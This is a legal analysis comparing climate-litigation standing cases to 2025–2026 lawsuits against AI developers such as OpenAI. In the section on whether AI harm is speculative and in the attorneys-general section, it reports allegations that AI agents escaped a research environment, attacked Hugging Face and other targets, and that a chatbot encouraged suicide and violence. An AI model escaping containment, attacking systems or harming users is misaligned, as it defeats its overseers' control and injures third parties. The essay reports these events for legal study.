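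Justice Kavanaugh rejected this argument in *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), writing for a seven-justice majority of the Supreme Court. He asked why EPA and California were defending the rules if they had no effect. California had estimated that the rules would reduce demand for gasoline by more than $1 billion in 2020 and more than $10 billion in 2030. The producers only had to show a "predictable chain of events" leading from the court's order to at least one dollar of extra revenue, and they did not need sworn statements from economists or carmakers to do so.

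*Quick Take*, a summary by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy programme (EELP), quotes Justice Jackson's dissent, in which she warned that the case would feed the "unfortunate perception that moneyed interests enjoy an easier road to relief" than ordinary citizens.

The fuel producers had legal advantages that the *Juliana* plaintiffs lacked. They challenged one decision under a statute that allows such suits, and the court only had to cancel it. But their injury also depended on the choices of other people, namely carmakers and car buyers. If one dollar of relief is enough for a fuel company, it is fair to ask why a measurable cut in emissions should not be enough for someone whose home is flooding.

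### Suits with narrower targets

Twenty-two young people, several of them from *Juliana*, asked that question in *Lighthiser v. Trump*. They challenged three executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025. One directed agencies to remove obstacles to energy production, one declared an energy emergency, and one promoted coal. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction against carrying out the orders and the cancellation of what agencies had already done under them, but they did not ask for a plan.

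In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana held a two-day hearing in September 2025, at which the government called no witnesses. His October ruling accepted much of the plaintiffs' case. One plaintiff, Joseph Lee, had asthma that wildfire smoke threatened to worsen, and another, Avery McRae, had fled three hurricanes in a year. Jesse Jenkins, an energy expert, estimated that the challenged executive orders would add emissions equivalent to 205 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2027 and 510 million by 2035.

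The government pointed out that the world emits more than 37 billion tons a year, so the 2027 figure is only about 0.6% of the total. Some of the expected regulatory changes also hadn't happened yet. Christensen still found injury and traceability, because the experts considered the increase scientifically significant. He also thought that if one dollar was enough in *Diamond*, a reduction of 205 million tons a year should be too.

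Christensen still dismissed the case because he thought the injunction was beyond his power. He would have had to examine every climate-related action by the agencies since January 20, 2025 and decide whether it carried out one of the three orders. Some of the documents the plaintiffs submitted did not mention the orders, and others cited them alongside separate legal authorities. He called the request "hundreds of lawsuits being brought in a single case". He dismissed it reluctantly and said he would welcome the case back if the appeals court read *Juliana* differently.

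While the appeal was pending, another youth suit failed in the same appeals court. Eighteen minors from California had challenged the way EPA weighs the costs and benefits of climate rules. Under government guidelines, analysts usually *discount* future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 2% a year, a benefit worth $1 million in fifty years counts for about $370,000 today. The minors argued that this discriminates against children and leads to weaker limits on emissions.

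Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *G.B. v. USEPA*, rejected the discrimination theory for lack of an injury. The guidelines do not single out children, and a policy that merely affects one group more than another is not unconstitutional discrimination. The government conceded that at least one plaintiff had alleged a real climate injury, but Smith found that the injury was not traceable to discounting. For discounting to cause that injury, EPA would have to consider a new climate rule, discount its effects, and rely on the result. The rule would then have to be weaker than it would otherwise have been, the extra emissions would have to worsen the climate, and the worse climate would have to harm the plaintiffs.

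Smith considered the first three steps speculative, particularly because the administration had told EPA not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. The request for a declaration failed on redressability, which *Juliana* had already settled. A different part of the suit therefore failed on each of the three requirements.

The minors had cited *Diamond*, and Smith answered that the fuel producers relied on "predictable, commonsense inferences" about a market. Judges were thus willing to predict that carmakers would respond to the repeal of a rule, but not what officials would do with a guideline. This distinction is partly reasonable, because an agency has legal discretion and its priorities change with elections. In practice, though, it favours plaintiffs who lose money because of regulation over those harmed by the lack of it, so Jackson's complaint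 has some force.

On June 2, 2026, another Ninth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of *Lighthiser v. Trump* on broader grounds than Christensen had given. The panel did not decide whether the plaintiffs had an injury. It found no traceability, because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the executive orders caused the agencies' actions. It also found that an injunction was unlikely to help, since the agencies might do much the same under other laws, and that issuing one was beyond a court's power because it would "effectively place one federal district court in charge of executive branch energy policy". Unlike *Juliana* and *G.B.*, the decision sets no general precedent because it is unpublished.

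The Ninth Circuit panel added that the plaintiffs were trying to get around the procedures Congress has set for challenging agency decisions, which courts normally review one at a time. Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, objects that this forces the plaintiffs to fight "agency action by agency action" while the harm grows. Their frustration is understandable, because in 2020 the Ninth Circuit let the *Juliana* plaintiffs combine many policies in one constitutional claim on the grounds that challenges to separate decisions could not address the policies' combined effect.

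Narrowing the target therefore reduced what the court was asked to order, but it created other obstacles to standing. A suit against all of federal energy policy can show a large contribution to climate change, but it asks for more than a judge can order. A suit against three presidential orders asks for somewhat less, but the government can reach the same result by another route. The narrowest suit would challenge a single decision, such as the one that let the Spring Creek coal mine in Montana operate for another 16 years. A judge could easily cancel that decision, but the mine's coal accounts for a tiny share of world emissions, and under *Bellon* that could defeat traceability. Three of the *Lighthiser* plaintiffs live near the trains that carry the coal, and their exposure to its dust would probably be a better basis for a suit than the mine's effect on the climate.

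### Held v. Montana

Young plaintiffs have won in state court. In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen of them challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews of projects. Montana's constitution expressly guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". The plaintiffs won at trial in 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court affirmed the decision six to one in December 2024. The court held that the guarantee covers a stable climate and rejected the state's argument that its emissions were too small to matter.

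Article III's limits did not apply in the Montana case, although the state has its own standing rules. Because the right was express, the plaintiffs also avoided a dispute over whether the state constitution protects the climate at all. The court struck down the restriction without having to design or supervise an energy policy. The practical gain is smaller than the one sought in *Juliana*, because an agency may still approve a coal mine after considering its emissions. Only a few other states have a comparable constitutional right, and the federal Constitution has none. Rikki Held, the lead plaintiff in the Montana case, was also among the plaintiffs who lost *Lighthiser*.

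## How the climate cases apply to AI-risk suits

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI. He represented himself and asked for an injunction keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company showed it had adopted "comprehensive safety measures". He cited *Massachusetts* to support his standing. Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), that September.

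### Hunt v. OpenAI

Hunt warned of damage to Hawaii's jobs, tourism, culture, infrastructure and democracy. Otake quoted his allegations that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian cultural practices, and has "the potential" to widen inequality, and she put those quoted words in italics. She found these harms too general to be concrete and, citing *Clapper*, too speculative to be "certainly impending". She did not discuss the alternative test of a "substantial risk", but Hunt would probably have failed that too, since he had not described any harm to himself.

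He based his personal stake on his expertise in AI safety and his long advocacy, which he said were enough under Hawaii Supreme Court decisions. Otake answered that federal courts apply a stricter rule. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer specialist had challenged the government's alleged readiness to launch nuclear missiles in response to a computerized warning. The appeals court said his professional insight was irrelevant; an expert may understand a danger better than other people but is no more exposed to it.

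Hunt also failed on redressability. OpenAI pointed out that other companies could keep offering comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market and that *Massachusetts* allows an order against a major contributor even when others remain free. Otake distinguished *Massachusetts* because Congress had given that plaintiff a procedural right and had given Hunt none. Judge Staton, dissenting in *Juliana*, thought a procedural right has no bearing on whether restraining one contributor reduces the harm, but the majority's reading prevails in the Ninth Circuit, which includes Hawaii.

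The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not rule out every suit of this kind. Judge Otake thought Hunt could "conceivably" describe a personal and imminent injury, and she gave him until October 8, 2025, to amend four of his five claims. She also declined to decide whether the case raised a political question.

The plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024) also included warnings about AI's risks to humanity in their complaint, and a federal judge in California told them they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The case was mainly about the use of personal data to train models, and the judge was objecting to a bloated complaint, so it is weak evidence about standing.

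*Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010) is a closer match. Two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the earth. They claimed a procedural right under the federal law that requires environmental impact statements. The Ninth Circuit still found no standing, because a speculative fear is not an injury and because a European organization had built the collider and controlled it. A procedural right therefore does not help a plaintiff who the court thinks is in no real danger. The precedent is less damaging to AI plaintiffs than it looks, however, because the collider's operators said it was safe, while the leaders of several AI companies say their technology might be catastrophic.

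### Whether the harm is still speculative

Events since Otake's ruling have made AI harm look less hypothetical. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four nonprofit groups list other incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

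A plaintiff can now allege attacks that AI systems have carried out, but those attacks injured Hugging Face and the other targets. In *Lujan*, the Court said that someone living beside a proposed dam would have standing to challenge the licensing process, while someone at the other end of the country would not. An advocate who has only read about the AI attacks is like the distant resident.

Even the victims would have trouble getting an injunction in federal court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court let a man whom police had choked seek damages, but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would need evidence that it was at risk of another attack. The 80 losses of control would help its case, though they are weak evidence of the risk to any single target.

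The court order a plaintiff seeks also has to match the injury. A hacked company could reasonably seek an order requiring OpenAI to isolate its experimental models properly. It would have a much harder time using the same break-in to stop AI development on the ground that a later model might kill everyone.

To show that larger danger, plaintiffs rely heavily on the developers' own statements. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A federal appeals court once held that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 200,000 was enough for standing, so a judge who believed Amodei's figure could hardly call the risk insubstantial. But the cancer estimate concerned a defined illness and a known chemical process, while Amodei's figure is a personal judgment about an outcome with no date and no agreed definition.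 It is also weaker than the evidence in Massachusetts v. EPA, where the state could show that the sea was already rising.

### Few developers, but many rivals

Causation looks easier to show than in the climate cases, because investigators can trace a cyberattack to one company's agents, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. There are also few leading developers. The nonprofits sued five groups of companies, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that, according to the states, ChatGPT alone has nearly half the American chatbot market. In *Massachusetts*, about 6% of world carbon dioxide emissions was enough to show causation.

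This advantage is greatest for harms that have already happened. Before a catastrophe, nobody knows whose model will cause it, and a developer's market share doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. If the fear is that a terrorist will use a model to design a weapon, the harm also depends on the terrorist's independent choice, which makes traceability harder to prove.

The objection about rivals is more serious, and arithmetic shows when it holds. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Stopping one developer lowers that chance to about 23%, and stopping five lowers it to 5%. With these invented numbers, an order against one company slightly reduces everyone's risk, just as lower American emissions slightly slow global warming.

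But the developers' risks may not be independent. If stopping one company sends its customers, researchers and money to its competitors, those competitors may grow faster and become more dangerous, and the total risk might not fall at all. Roberts made a similar point about China and India in his dissent in *Massachusetts*. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about how competitors would respond. After *Diamond*, the fuel producers' case, a court may accept a commonsense prediction about a market, but here such a prediction could easily help OpenAI.

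Suing several developers at once weakens the objection but does not remove it. Hunt faced a further problem because the order he sought would have applied only in Hawaii, so an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could still have attacked a computer in Honolulu.

### Suing a company instead of the government

*Massachusetts* and *Juliana* were suits against the federal government, while Hunt, the nonprofits and the state attorneys general have sued companies. This removes some obstacles. The plaintiff does not have to predict whether an agency would act if it lost, and *United States v. Texas* does not apply. Judges also fairly often order companies to stop harmful conduct.

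The court must still be able to say what the company has to do. Under Hunt's proposed order, a judge would have had to decide which safety measures were comprehensive enough, and perhaps decide again for each new model. That resembles the supervision that Judge Hurwitz refused to undertake in *Juliana*. A flat ban is easier to write, but it has greater consequences and still needs a definition of the models it covers. An order to keep experimental agents off the public internet would be the easiest to enforce, because a judge can check whether the company has complied.

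The larger gap is that no federal statute does for AI what the Clean Air Act did for greenhouse gases. Suppose Congress passes one. The statute requires an agency to make safety rules for any AI model that the agency judges likely to endanger essential computer systems. It also lets a state petition for a rule and challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court. An AI agent then breaks into Ohio's medical records, and repairs cost the state $5 million. Ohio petitions for a rule on how developers must contain models during testing. The agency refuses, saying that the rule would help foreign competitors.

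Ohio would have a good case for standing. It has lost money, and its records are still exposed. Because it has a procedural right, it need only show some possibility that the agency would reconsider and reduce the risk. The agency could object that foreign models would remain dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected the equivalent argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The order would also be as modest as the one in that case. A hospital that had suffered the same break-in might have nearly as strong a case if the statute let it sue, although after *Murthy* it could not count on the looser standard of redressability.

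Ohio's suit depends on the right to petition for a general rule. If the statute only let Ohio demand that the agency punish a particular company, the government would cite *United States v. Texas* to argue that Ohio lacks standing.

Now suppose there has been no break-in, and Ohio relies on a forecast that some future model will kill most of its residents. The government would cite *Sancho* and call the forecast speculation. Ohio could answer that the woman beside the dam had not been flooded either, and that a large enough danger would put everyone in her position. This answer is logically sound, and Stevens's footnote about drastic injuries supports it. But Ohio would still need persuasive evidence that the danger is real, and the present Court has shown little enthusiasm for expanding *Massachusetts*.

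### The nonprofits' suit in California

Plaintiffs can avoid Article III by suing in state court, and most plaintiffs in the 2026 suits have. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

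The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. A private plaintiff may sue under this law only after losing money or property because of the practice. A defence brief republished by HackerNoon quotes the California Supreme Court's 2011 description of this test as "substantially narrower" than federal standing. The brief also cites a federal ruling that an imminent risk of future costs is not enough, so even a well-founded fear of catastrophe would not qualify.

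The nonprofits say that advances in AI have already forced them to divert resources from planned work to the new threats (Dino, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*). California law is unusually favorable to this argument. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer over staff time it had spent responding to the insurer's policy. An organization can qualify for standing if it spent the resources to protect an existing mission and did not spend them on the lawsuit itself.

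Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative seem well placed to meet this test because they had other work to put aside. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder to show that it diverted resources, because AI risk is its main work. The companies will probably argue that the groups chose to campaign on a new subject.

The same losses would do little to establish the nonprofits' standing in federal court. In the mifepristone case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. Yet moving the suit to federal court would give the companies only a limited advantage, because a federal court that finds no Article III standing in a case removed from state court normally sends it back instead of ending it. The companies would also have to show that the federal court had jurisdiction over a claim that, on its face, arises under state law.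 Oil companies spent years trying to move climate suits by cities and states into federal court, and appeals courts sent most of them back.

The nonprofits probably have a bigger problem than standing. California judges can refuse relief under the Unfair Competition Law when granting it would require them to settle complex economic policy. A state appeals court refused relief for this reason in a 2001 dispute over health-care financing. Deciding whether five of the world's leading AI developers may build better models is at least as complex. The concern that defeated *Juliana* could therefore arise under state law too, even though Article III does not apply. By contrast, the Montana court in *Held* only had to strike down a restriction in a statute.

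### The attorneys general

State officials can sue more easily. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). His claims are under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the community's rights. The law authorizes him to sue for the people of California, so he does not have to show that he or the state lost money.

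The California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. Under *Clapper*, such spending would be a weak basis for standing in a private federal suit unless the danger was imminent. In the Attorney General's suit, it is part of the argument that OpenAI's conduct harms the public. His suit also focuses on how OpenAI secures and monitors its testing, which would be easier for a court to regulate than AI development in general.

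Eight other attorneys general had sued OpenAI on October 14. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and each filed in a court of their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. They say the chatbot has encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

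Most of the states' complaints concern harm they say has already happened, so the suits are only partly about AI risk. But the states also complain about rogue agents, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of them. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

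Consumer-protection laws let state officials act against deceptive business practices, so the attorneys general can get into court with evidence about ChatGPT's users and then raise the larger danger from AI. The judge must still find that the remedy is connected to the violation. Proof that OpenAI misled parents would more readily justify an order about advertising or age checks than a limit on self-improving AI.

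OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It told reporters that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack.

### What commentators compare these suits to

Little commentary on the climate comparison has been published. Hunt made the comparison in his own case, and OpenAI and Otake rejected it. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt argued that federal courts had recognized claims like his against technology companies as viable. But that argument concerns whether a company can be liable to someone it has injured, and Hunt lost because he had not shown that OpenAI had injured him.

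Others compare AI suits to those over tobacco and social media. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* argues that AI companies cannot blame third parties for harmful content, as social media platforms did, because their own models generate it. If a chatbot had harmed a child, this argument would help the family prove causation. It is less useful in a suit over the risk that a criminal will misuse a model to cause a disaster.

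Bernard and Hendrix compare the attorneys general's suits to those against Meta. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children. The states thus changed a company's behaviour without a final judgment, which neither Massachusetts nor the *Juliana* plaintiffs were in a position to do. But a company can add child-safety features and stay in business much as before, so it would have far more reason to fight an order to stop building its next AI model.
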